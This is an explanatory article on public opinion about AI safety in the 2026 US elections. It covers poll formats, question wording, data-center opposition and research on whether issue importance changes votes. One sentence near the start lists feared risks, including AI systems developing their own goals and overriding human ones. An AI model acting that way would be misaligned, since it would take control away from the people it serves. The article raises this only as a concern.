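# When AI safety could decide elections: public concern, votes and legislation

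## What it would mean for AI safety to decide an election

Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, *The Argument*, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters about artificial intelligence (AI). Lakshya Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that highly.

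AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, such as people losing control of them or someone using one to kill on a large scale. For years the discussion was mostly among researchers, company executives and the policymakers they could reach, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. By 2026 the subject had reached election campaigns. In a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 68% of US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

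The public can favor a policy by two to one and still never choose candidates based on it. Most of the research on when public opinion affects votes comes from the United States, and some of it depends on American rules, such as primary elections or a Senate in which most bills need 60 of 100 votes, so it may not apply to other countries.

### AI safety and the other complaints about AI

Andy Masley, who blogs about the environmental effects of AI and also worries about its larger dangers, gives a fair list of what people in the field fear. Malicious people could use AI as a weapon. Society could come to run on AI processes that no human can follow. A small group could use AI to take power and keep it permanently. AI systems could develop their own goals and override human ones. Voters also have more immediate complaints about AI, and a poll question about "AI" will capture all these concerns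 together.

The loudest public argument about AI in 2026 was over data centers, buildings full of computers, many of them now built to train and run AI. In March, 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. When Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that the buildings use, and about a fifth each mentioned local quality of life and costs such as higher utility bills. Masley notes that 14% gave a negative view of AI and 13% a specific worry about it. Gallup did not publish the overlap, so between 14% and 27% of the answers mentioned AI, and many of those will have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

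People's stated reasons for opposing data centers can mislead, but other evidence from the Annenberg surveys also suggests that the opposition is not mostly displaced fear of AI. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in June and July, while opinion about AI in general and about regulating it stayed the same. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed data centers at similar rates, 64% and 60%. If the opposition were mostly displaced fear of AI, it should be noticeably lower among heavy users.

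According to Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), however, fighting a data center may feel to some people like the only tangible way to register anger about AI. That is probably true of some opponents, since a town council hearing is easier to attend than a debate about model testing, but no one has produced good enough evidence to show that it is true of most.

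Jobs and children make up most of the rest. Seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Annenberg researchers asked whether AI would do good or harm in 13 areas, and the share expecting harm exceeded the share expecting good by 46 points on employment and by 50 points on children's safety online. An age limit may satisfy a parent who wants chatbots kept away from a 13-year-old, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a system that could help someone build a biological weapon.

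Advocates disagree about whether these grievances help. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own, and that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will bring people to a protest. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would end up dropping extinction risk, the reason it was built. Masley suspects that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules on the industry to avoid catastrophe. A politician who had backed a ban would already have credit for acting on AI, and a later bill on dangerous models would look like a repeat. Masley says he is unsure of this, and nobody seems to have tested his guess about voters, but it is a reason not to count every vote against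 a data center as a vote for AI safety.

### Concern, priority, salience and issue publics

Four terms keep apart things that conversation about public opinion tends to run together.

Concern means saying in a survey that something is worrying or dangerous, for example that AI will probably wipe out humanity.

Priority, which political scientists also call issue importance, is how high a voter ranks an issue against others. A voter who chooses a senator because of the senator's plans on health insurance is giving priority to health insurance.

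Salience is how prominent an issue is to the public at a given time. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of Covid-19, which rose to the top of voters' worries within weeks in 2020 and gave way to the economy after 2021. Salience can rise while priority stays low. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year.

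An issue public is a group of people who hold firm, lasting views on an issue and care about it much more than other people do. One example is Americans who will write letters, give money and turn out to vote against any new limit on guns. Some members are single-issue voters, who will vote against a candidate they otherwise prefer because of that issue.

People can be concerned about an issue without voting on it because they have only one vote with which to judge a politician on many issues at once, as Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*. An issue that ranks sixth or tenth on a voter's list mostly doesn't affect their choice. A ballot measure lets voters decide one policy directly, so opinions that had no effect on the candidate races count. Both things happened on the same day in November 2026. According to Mills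 (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, while the pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that voters said had driven their vote.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

When people say an issue decided an election, they can mean that it changed who won, what candidates promised, or how legislators voted because they feared losing. An issue can do any one of these without the other two.

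A change in who wins is the strictest of the three, because it requires comparing the result with what would have happened in the same year, with the same candidates, but with no dispute over AI safety. That standard is easy to meet in a very close race. If the margin is 500 votes, 251 voters switching sides would have reversed the result, and the advocates of half a dozen causes can each claim with some justification that their voters decided the race. In a race with a ten-point margin, almost no single issue could have changed the winner.

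Promises are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar Mills covered that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the 2026 election approached. He took this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen either man's private polling. The issue may well have influenced both governors, but since Abbott lost and Shapiro won, their results don't show whether it influenced voters. Both shifts also concerned data centers, so they are not much evidence about AI safety.

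An issue can change legislators' votes without any seat changing hands. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) found that Democratic US senators, who serve six-year terms, became more likely to vote pro-gun as their re-election came closer. They only had to believe that they might lose, and such a belief can be wrong. An issue can therefore be decisive in Congress while having little weight in the electorate, at least until someone tests the belief.

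*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) distinguishes two ways in which policy comes to follow public opinion: elections replace the people in office, or the people in office anticipate the next election and adjust. It found that policy in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court responded to changes in opinion, though the mechanism differed between institutions. The study concerned the country's general liberal or conservative drift, so it shows that politicians anticipate elections, but not that a single issue most people rank low can make them adjust.

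### Primaries, midterms and super PACs

Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. The elections halfway through a president's four-year term are called midterms. Fewer people vote in midterms than in presidential elections, so committed voters make up a larger share of those who do. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the most recent midterms, on November 3, 2026, gave Democrats control of Congress.

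Before the general election, voters in most states choose each party's candidate in a primary. Many districts lean so far toward one party that its primary in effect decides who wins the seat. Turnout is usually much lower than in November, so a few thousand voters can matter a great deal. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so party loyalty doesn't affect the choice, and a voter can switch candidates because of AI without helping the other party.

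A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of the AI industry's large super PACs, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates of both parties who favor regulation, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had become the largest corporate donor of the 2024 elections. Spending on that scale, by either side, can make legislators nervous about an issue that few constituents mention.

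### A broad swing or a small group

An issue can gain influence when many voters each give it somewhat more weight, as they do with the economy in a recession. Parties then compete over which of them the public trusts to handle the problem, a reputation political scientists call issue ownership. Good Authority doubts that parties can cause such a shift through messaging alone, since events raise an issue more than campaigns do and parties mostly take advantage of concern that is already growing. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs made the same point about AI, worrying that it would take a crisis to change its salience.

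The alternative is steady pressure from a small group that votes on the issue every time. Members of an issue public turn out more, give more money and contact their representatives more than other people. Seth Hill (2022), a political scientist, argues that this activity, because it takes time and money, shows politicians which people will act on an opinion and which merely hold it. His example is the defeat of new gun laws after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, when large majorities supported regulation but a committed minority actively opposed it.

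The small-group route needs far fewer people, which makes it attractive to a cause that few voters rank highly. But it suits AI safety less well than gun rights, because the gun lobby's great successes have been in stopping laws, and advocates of AI safety mostly want new ones passed. The American system gives a determined minority many places to stop a law. The 2% of voters from the June poll might be the start of an issue public, though a single survey answer from spring 2026 is thin evidence of a firm and lasting view.

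### What has to be true

Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, set six conditions for saying that someone had voted on an issue, and estimated how many voters met them in the 1972 presidential election. Candidates had to differ on it. The voter had to find it salient, have a position, and know accurately where the candidates stood. The voter's intended vote had to match that judgment of the candidates, and the judgment had to come before the choice of candidate. Those conditions stop at the individual voter. To get from there to an election result, and then to a law, takes a longer list, and it makes sense to check it in this order:

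1. **Priority.** Some voters have to rank AI safety near the top. The 6% in Jain's poll is a ceiling on how many put it in their top two at that time, because it includes everyone who named AI for any reason.
2. **A visible difference between candidates.** If both candidates favor testing powerful models, or neither ever mentions it, a voter who cares has nothing to act on. Agreement across parties, which helps a bill, hurts here. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little on AI, and a candidate has little reason to pick a fight on those terms.
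3. **Willingness to switch.** The voter has to be ready to abandon a candidate they would otherwise support, or to vote when they would have stayed home. Meier and Campbell's last condition matters most at this point. Plenty of people choose a candidate first and pick up the candidate's views afterwards, and in a survey they look exactly like issue voters.
4. **Enough votes where margins are small.** A hundred thousand worried voters in safe districts can change less than two thousand in a close one, or in a primary.
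5. **Organization.** Someone has to tell voters which candidate is which, and make sure that the loser, and everyone watching, knows why they lost. A small group can't do without this. A broad swing can sometimes manage on news coverage alone.
6. **A path through the legislature.** Winners still need a bill, a committee willing to take it up, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president who will sign it.

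## Measuring how high voters rank AI

AI drove 1% of votes in the 2026 midterms, according to a Cygnal polling figure reported by Mills. In an October survey covered in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% of respondents ranked AI among the most important issues. In an NBC News exit poll reported in Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centers had been at least a major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. All three results can be right because the pollsters asked different questions.

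Pollsters usually measure an issue's priority in one of four ways. They ask people to name the most important problem in their own words, to choose one or two issues from a list, to rate each issue separately, or to say whether a particular issue was a factor in their vote.

### Naming a problem in one's own words

On October 10–12, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country today, then sorted the answers into categories. Inflation came first (22%), followed by presidential leadership (14%) and the economy (12%). There was no category for AI. Answers of "AI" probably went into "other" (2%), unless they mentioned jobs or power bills and were counted under the economy or inflation.

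Asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list, is the hardest way for an issue to rank high, because respondents have to think of it themselves. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the question mixes up how important an issue is to people and how much of a problem it is at the moment. A voter who always cares about the economy may stop naming it when times are good.

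The flaw probably lowers the number for AI safety. Someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years can still honestly say that inflation is the biggest problem today. The question also asks about the country, not what decides a person's vote. A result near zero therefore shows that few voters think of AI first, but it is weaker evidence about how many would vote based on it if a campaign raised the issue.

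### Choosing from a list

In June 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters a list of 16 issues and asked which was the biggest facing the country "if you had to choose just one", and then which was second. AI got 1% as first choice and 4% as first or second. The cost of living got 29% and 46%. The news outlet Puck (2026) published July results for the same question, in which AI got 2% as first choice and again 4% as first or second. The change from 1% to 2% is too small to show a trend, since it would be ten people in a sample of 1,000.

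Survey questions that make people choose between issues are closer to voting, since voters have only one vote for each office. But the share who choose an issue then depends on what other problems people are worried about. In 2026 those included inflation and a war with Iran. If prices had stopped rising, AI's share might have gone up a few points without anyone becoming more worried about it.

The number of issues voters can pick also affects the results. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) let 3,000 midterm voters pick five issues after the election, and 60% picked inflation and the cost of living. That is twice the share who chose the cost of living as their single issue in June, and much of the difference must come from having four more picks.

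A poll's list of issues can also leave AI out. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts which issue Congress should make a top priority, and 1% chose AI. AI was not an option in the four earlier rounds, from February 2025 to February 2026. Pollsters list the issues they already expect to matter, so a new issue tends to be added late, and a chart can then make concern about it seem to have appeared suddenly. Here the omission hid very little, since so few voters chose AI once it was listed.

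Cygnal's 1% also seems to belong to this format, since its founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "the bottom option", which implies a list. Mills gives no sample size, dates or exact wording, so it isn't clear whether voters could pick more than one reason. The figure is hard to rely on by itself, but it is close to what Echelon and Puck reported.

### Rating each issue separately

The 35% comes from a survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12 by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC). Respondents could include any number of issues among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes, 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent included more than three of the five issues.

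Rating questions inflate minor issues because respondents can call AI important without rating health care any lower. The pollster has also just mentioned AI, and respondents may feel careless saying that a serious-sounding subject doesn't matter. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports another AP-NORC question, in which about 8 in 10 registered voters made lowering the cost of living one of the highest priorities for the next Congress, and about 7 in 10 said the same about ending the Iran war.

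Some people rate nearly every issue as important. Gallup found in October that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). That may reflect anger among supporters of the party out of power as much as their views on any one issue.

Ratings are still useful for comparing issues within one survey. AI's 35% was about half of health care's figure and 50 points below the economy's. Ratings can also pick up an issue that is fourth on many people's lists, which a single-choice question would miss. However, the 35% may cover only registered voters rather than all adults. An earlier article, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), gave 62% for the Iran war among all adults in what was probably the same survey, so the later figure of 64% may be for registered voters only.

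Results also depend on how strongly the top answer is worded. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters told Pew Research Center the economy was "very important" to their vote. Gallup counted only people who answered "extremely important", and got 47% for the Iran war and 30% for data center construction. A result of 30% on Gallup's scale is therefore stronger than 30% on Pew's would be.

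### Saying that something was a factor

Exit polls, which survey people as they vote, often ask whether an issue was a factor. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%). The combined share was 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) likewise reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in the CBS exit poll but not the most crucial issue.

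Lundry describes an experiment that shows how much of such a figure can come from the wording. In late October, the polling company TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centers had influenced them.

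The question "How much did it influence you?" assumes that there was some influence, and many people go along with the assumption. Respondents were split at random and the two halves differed only in the question, so the 24-point gap is good evidence about wording, even though OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have welcomed a low number. A similar reduction would bring NBC's 56% down to about a third, but that is a rough guess because NBC's question was not the same as TrueDot's.

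In the Associated Press (AP) Election Day survey, the AP Voter Poll, about one in four voters also called AI data centers crucial. The NBC, CBS and AP results probably come from the same interviews, so they are not three independent findings. Before the election, the Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections* listed all three among six news organizations that planned to use a single survey, the Voter Poll by the research company SSRS. Their similar results are consistent with this. NBC and CBS both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the AP reported about three-quarters.

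In the autumn results, the single-choice questions gave figures of 1% to 3%, and the rating and factor questions gave figures more than seven times as high:

| Poll and source | Date (2026) | Sample | Question, as reported | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov | October 10–12 | 1,403 registered voters | Most important problem facing the country, in own words | No AI category; "other" 2% |
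| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election | Not given | What drove their vote | AI 1%, last |
| TrueDot, in Lundry | October 29 | 1,952 registered voters | Most important issue in their vote, from 15 | Data centers 3%, 14th |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Which issues were among the most important to their vote | AI 35% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | October 1–19 | Registered voters | Importance of data center construction to their vote for Congress | "Extremely important" 30% |
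| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | Election Day survey | Voters | Whether AI data centers were a factor | "Crucial" about 25% |
| NBC exit poll, in Lundry | Election Day survey | Voters | Whether AI and data centers were a factor | "Crucial" 23%, "major" 33% |
| CBS exit poll, in CBS News | Election Day survey | Voters | Whether AI data centers were a factor | "Major factor" for over half |

### Why a data center question does not measure concern about safety

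Most of those figures concern data centers, either alone or combined with AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Even the 15% who named harms from AI probably include people thinking of lost jobs or fake videos.

Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. Noise, land and power bills can explain the 25-point rise in opposition between the national and local questions. Fear of AI can't, because a model trained in Nevada would be as dangerous to someone in New Jersey as one trained down the road.

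In June, most Americans expected data centers to harm the environment and local resources, but few said they knew a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026).

An importance rating also doesn't show which side of the issue a voter is on. The 30% in Gallup's poll who called data center construction extremely important to their vote could include an electrician who wants the work. Even among opponents, the issue may have had little effect on how they voted. CBS found that 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, opponents of local data centers voted for Brown, according to the exit poll published by CBS News (2026). But 87% of Democrats nationally were opponents, compared with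 62% of Republicans, so that pattern would have appeared even if no one had switched sides over data centers.

### How far wording shapes support for rules

Support for regulating AI is measured separately from the priority voters give it, and is much higher. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. In it, 65% preferred that the government require a review of the most capable AI models, and 22% preferred a voluntary review. The institute, a think tank that favors stricter AI rules, recruited respondents from opt-in online panels and weighted the results to match the electorate by age, sex, race, education and 2024 vote.

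The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The 78% came from a forced choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, which only 8% chose. The standards option named extreme risks such as biological weapons, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support was 65% when the alternative was voluntary review, a position AI companies might defend, which drew nearly three times the share that chose no regulation.

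In a forced choice, the same policy can look popular or unpopular depending on the alternative. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's won 63% to 17% against no regulation but lost 66% to 21% against mandatory standards. Support for a ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them. These questions measure only which of two options people prefer, and many who chose a ban may have wanted some rules rather than a ban in particular.

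The highest figures came from statements without a competing option. The institute found that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. People tend to agree with poll statements, and these included no drawback. But including one doesn't always reduce support much. In Quinnipiac's September 24–27 poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes. Calling AI guardrails important commits a respondent to very little, and 91% did so in the same poll.

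Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) asked midterm voters to choose between progressive and conservative positions, and more regulation of AI won by 48 points. The group's own progressive staff described both positions, which probably accounts for some of that margin. Progressive positions also won on most other issues in the survey, including immigration and crime, where Republicans are traditionally strong, which is another reason to suspect the wording. Still, AI regulation won by more than the progressive positions on health care (36 points) and tariffs (26 points), which the same staff described to the same voters.

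In October, a poll by the news agency Reuters and Ipsos also found that most voters wanted new government regulations on AI and thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took its risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Majority support for rules therefore seems real. Whether it is 60% or 85% depends mostly on the question asked, so an argument shouldn't depend on the exact number.

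### Who worries most

Concern about AI varies most by age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. The figure was 65% among women and 47% among men. The youngest group was also the most evenly divided on policy, with 50% preferring required review to voluntary review. Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, especially in midterms, so people who vote are probably somewhat more worried about AI than the public as a whole.

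Differences between the parties are smaller, with 61% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so the nine-point gap between the parties could be partly chance. The institute calls partisan differences negligible, which was true of the off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans). But the Annenberg survey found a 22-point gap on whether the government had done too little about AI, probably because it asked people to judge the government's record, and with a Republican in the White House many of them were also judging the president. In October, 49% of adults trusted neither party on AI, according to ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

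The institute's question was about AI in general, so its figures can't show which group worries most about catastrophe.

### Reading a new poll

When a new poll on AI appears, these checks catch most mistakes:

1. Find the pollster's questionnaire and read the exact question. If only a news story is available, treat the number as provisional.
2. Check what the question is about. "AI", "data centers" and "AI and data centers" will get different answers, and none of them is the same as AI safety.
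3. Identify the format, and compare the result only with others in the same format. A rise from 4% in a top-two question to 35% in a rating question isn't a rise.
4. Look up what the leading issue scored on the same question. AI at 35% means one thing if the leader has 40%, and another if it has 85%.
5. Check who answered and when. All adults, registered voters and people who had just voted are different groups, and a poll taken the week after an AI incident may not hold up.
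6. If the question is about a policy, read the option it competed against. See whether people could answer "not sure" and whether anyone mentioned a cost.
7. Turn small percentages into people. A jump from 1% to 3% among 1,000 respondents is 20 people.

A poll, or a story about one, deserves more suspicion if it gives a percentage without the question, or if its headline uses a stronger word than the answers did. The day after the midterms, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported in its subheading that a majority of voters had called data centers "a top issue". In the exit poll, those voters had called data centers a major factor, and voters gave that answer more often about at least four other subjects.

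Voters' forecasts can also be mistaken for their priorities. The AI Policy Institute highlights that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but someone can make that guess about other people without planning to base their own vote on AI.

The hardest sign to spot is a conclusion that depends on an option missing from the question. The institute writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data center if it comes with guardrails. Those figures appear to come from a question in which the only alternative was a data center without rules. When voters could also reject the data center, 47% accepted it.

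## Testing whether a stated priority changes votes

Some of the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues in the June poll may have voted in November as they would have if AI had never come up. Political scientists have studied for decades whether people who call an issue important give it more weight when they vote, and the evidence that they do is weaker than most people would expect.

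These studies build on a 1964 essay in which the political scientist Philip Converse introduced the term "issue public." He suggested that people who pay little attention to politics in general may still hold settled opinions on a subject they care about. Later researchers predicted from this that the more important a voter says an issue is, the more the candidates' positions on it should affect that voter's choice.

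To test the prediction, researchers usually measure how much closer a voter is to one candidate than to the other. Suppose a scale on AI rules runs from 1 (companies test their own models) to 7 (the government must approve every powerful model before release). A voter at 6 is 1 point away from a candidate at 5 and 4 points away from a candidate at 2, so she is 3 points closer to the first. The prediction is that this difference will affect her vote more if she calls AI extremely important than if she calls it unimportant.

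### Krosnick's evidence that importance matters

By the 1980s, several studies had found little or no such effect. Krosnick (1988), in *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, argued that their methods had hidden it. Many had relied on each voter's own idea of where the candidates stood. But voters tend to assume that a candidate they like agrees with them, and sometimes they adopt that candidate's opinion. Both habits make voters look close to their favorite on issues that didn't affect their choice. Krosnick thought both were more common on issues people cared little about. He dealt with the first by using the whole sample's average placement of each candidate.

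He applied this method to the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys, for 1968, 1980 and 1984. The surveys covered 13 issues, and each year's sample had between 1,673 and 2,990 people. Among people who gave an issue the lowest importance, those at the liberal end were on average 14 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than those at the conservative end, compared with 42 points among people who gave it the highest importance.

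The pattern varied by issue. On social welfare in 1980, the gap rose from 2 points to 60. On abortion that year, opinions barely predicted votes at any level of importance. On guaranteed jobs in 1984, the gap was largest among people who cared least.

The study has two weaknesses. In 1968, interviewers asked how important a problem had been in deciding the respondent's vote, and they asked after the election, so some people were probably explaining a choice they had already made. The results also shrink once the analysis includes party, ideology and other characteristics. Before that step, importance had a statistically significant effect on votes for 8 of the 13 issues, and after it for only 2. (The effect on how warmly people felt about the candidates survived for about half the issues.)

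Controlling for party can understate an issue's effect on votes. If someone became a Democrat because of social welfare policy, treating party as a separate cause hides some of that policy's influence. But hardly anyone has chosen a party because of AI safety. The main question for a new issue is whether it moves people away from the party they already support, so the stricter analysis, which controls for party, is more relevant here.

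### A longer run of elections

Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, repeated the test on every American National Election Study from 1980 to 2008 that asked people how important issues were to them. They ran 48 tests, on subjects from abortion to power plant emissions. Like Krosnick, they used the sample's average placement of the candidates, and they controlled for party, ideology and views of the economy.

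Importance increased the effect of candidates' positions in 36 of the 48 tests, but the increase was statistically significant in only 8. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. On average, being closer to a candidate counted for about 5 percentage points more among people who rated the issue above the median in importance than among those who rated it below. The difference averaged 17 points in the 8 significant tests and 3 points in the other 40. These results look more like a small effect that varies a lot between issues than like no effect.

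Statistical methods can't fully isolate the effect of one issue on votes in surveys of real elections. Each election offers one pair of major candidates, whose positions come with a party, a record and a personality. A voter who cares about taxes and chooses the Republican may like the tax policy or something else about Republicans.

### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment avoids the bundling by inventing candidates. An experiment on AI rules might go like this:

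1. About a week beforehand, ask respondents for their own positions on several issues, including AI rules, and how important each issue is to them. If they answered on the same day, they might try to make their choices match.
2. List the characteristics that will vary, such as party, age, occupation and position on AI, and the possible values of each.
3. Have a computer pick a value at random for each characteristic of two candidates, and show the candidates side by side.
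4. Ask the respondent which one they would vote for.
5. Repeat with new pairs, perhaps five times per person.
6. Compare how often candidates with each position on AI win.

One pair might look like this:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrat | Republican |
| Age | 48 | 61 |
| Occupation | Teacher | Lawyer |
| Taxes on the rich | Raise them | Leave them as they are |
| AI rules | Let companies decide how to test their models | Require government review of the most powerful models |

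A Democrat who wants government review has to give up either her party or her AI policy. If she picks Candidate B, that one choice doesn't show whether AI outweighed party or she just prefers lawyers. Over thousands of choices, candidates who favor review are as likely as the others to be Democrats or teachers, so a difference in how often they win must come from their position on AI. If they won 54% of the time and the others 46%, favoring review would raise a candidate's chance of winning by 8 percentage points on average.

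Researchers also need to know each respondent's own view, because supporters and opponents of a position can cancel each other out in the average. They can then measure how much people punish a candidate who disagrees with them. To test the prediction drawn from Converse, they check whether people who called the issue important punish such candidates more than others do.

Leeper and Robison ran an experiment of this kind in December 2016. They surveyed 1,013 Americans, and 743 of them returned a week later to choose one presidential candidate from each of five pairs, which gave 3,715 choices. Each pair had one Democrat and one Republican, who took random positions on immigration, taxes on the rich, ground troops against the Islamic State, limits on carbon emissions and a Pacific trade agreement.

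People from a candidate's own party were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate than people from the other party were. Agreement on the issues also helped a candidate, but its effect did not consistently depend on how important people rated the issue. On immigration, emissions and trade, agreement mattered about equally whether or not people called the issue important. From the lowest level of importance to the highest, the effect of agreement rose from 9 points to 25 on taxes and fell from 28 to 5 on ground troops, but neither change was statistically significant.

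The researchers also told some respondents that the trade agreement would probably not affect them. This lowered the importance people gave to trade but didn't change how much weight they gave the candidates' positions on it.

With 743 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect important to campaigns. A 16-point rise, like the one on taxes, could matter a great deal in a close race. The researchers also chose the five issues, so the experiment could not identify a respondent who always votes on abortion. It is therefore good evidence that a high importance rating on a typical issue does little to predict someone's vote, but weaker evidence about the few people who would abandon their party over one issue.

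### Working out importance from choices

If people can't say how much weight they give an issue, researchers can try to infer it from their choices. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, did this with 6,070 British respondents in January 2018. They wrote five possible positions on each of 34 issues. Each respondent gave their own position on seven issues, then saw three pairs of invented candidates with randomly assigned positions on three of those seven. For each pair, respondents could vote for either candidate or say they weren't sure.

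From these choices, Hanretty and colleagues estimated how far apart voters treat the five positions as being. Two positions are far apart if a candidate who moves from one to the other loses a lot of support from people who hold the first. The importance score is then the average distance between the positions of two randomly chosen members of the public:

importance = the sum, over every ordered pair of positions, of (share holding the first) × (share holding the second) × (distance between them)

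For example, if voters split evenly between two positions 1 unit apart, the score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If they split 95% to 5% between positions 2 units apart, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.19. An issue scores high only if voters disagree with each other about it and penalize candidates they disagree with.

The death penalty (0.85) and Britain's relationship with the European Union (0.84) came first, followed by nuclear weapons (0.75) and net migration (0.71). International trade came last (0.30), just below whether to fight inflation or unemployment (0.33). The high score for the death penalty is surprising, because Britain abolished it for murder in 1969 and no major party was campaigning on it. Hanretty and colleagues concluded that it could move votes about as much as the European Union if parties took opposing sides.

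Whether the National Health Service (NHS) should be public or private ranked only 23rd, at 0.41. Voters punished candidates who wanted to privatize it, but almost 80% held one of the two most pro-public positions and fewer than 5% held one of the two most pro-private ones.

As an election issue, AI safety would probably be more like the NHS than the death penalty, since large majorities favor required reviews and an off switch. Taking the unpopular side could hurt a candidate, but few have a reason to take it.

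These scores don't translate directly into votes. The invented candidates had no party, name or record, and respondents knew only three things about them, so an issue that would have little effect in a real election could decide the choice. The method is better for ranking issues than for estimating how many people would switch their votes.

### Small groups with particular concerns

Experiments that average over all participants can miss effects in small groups. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) developed a new way to measure who belongs to an issue public, a group of people who care strongly about a particular issue. They found that issue publics exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had assumed. They argue that researchers have therefore underestimated how much opinions on issues matter in elections.

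Leeper and Robison's results are compatible with a small group of people caring intensely about an issue and voting on it. If 2% of people did, a sample of 743 would contain about 15 of them, and their effect would be hidden by everyone else who rates the issue "extremely important".

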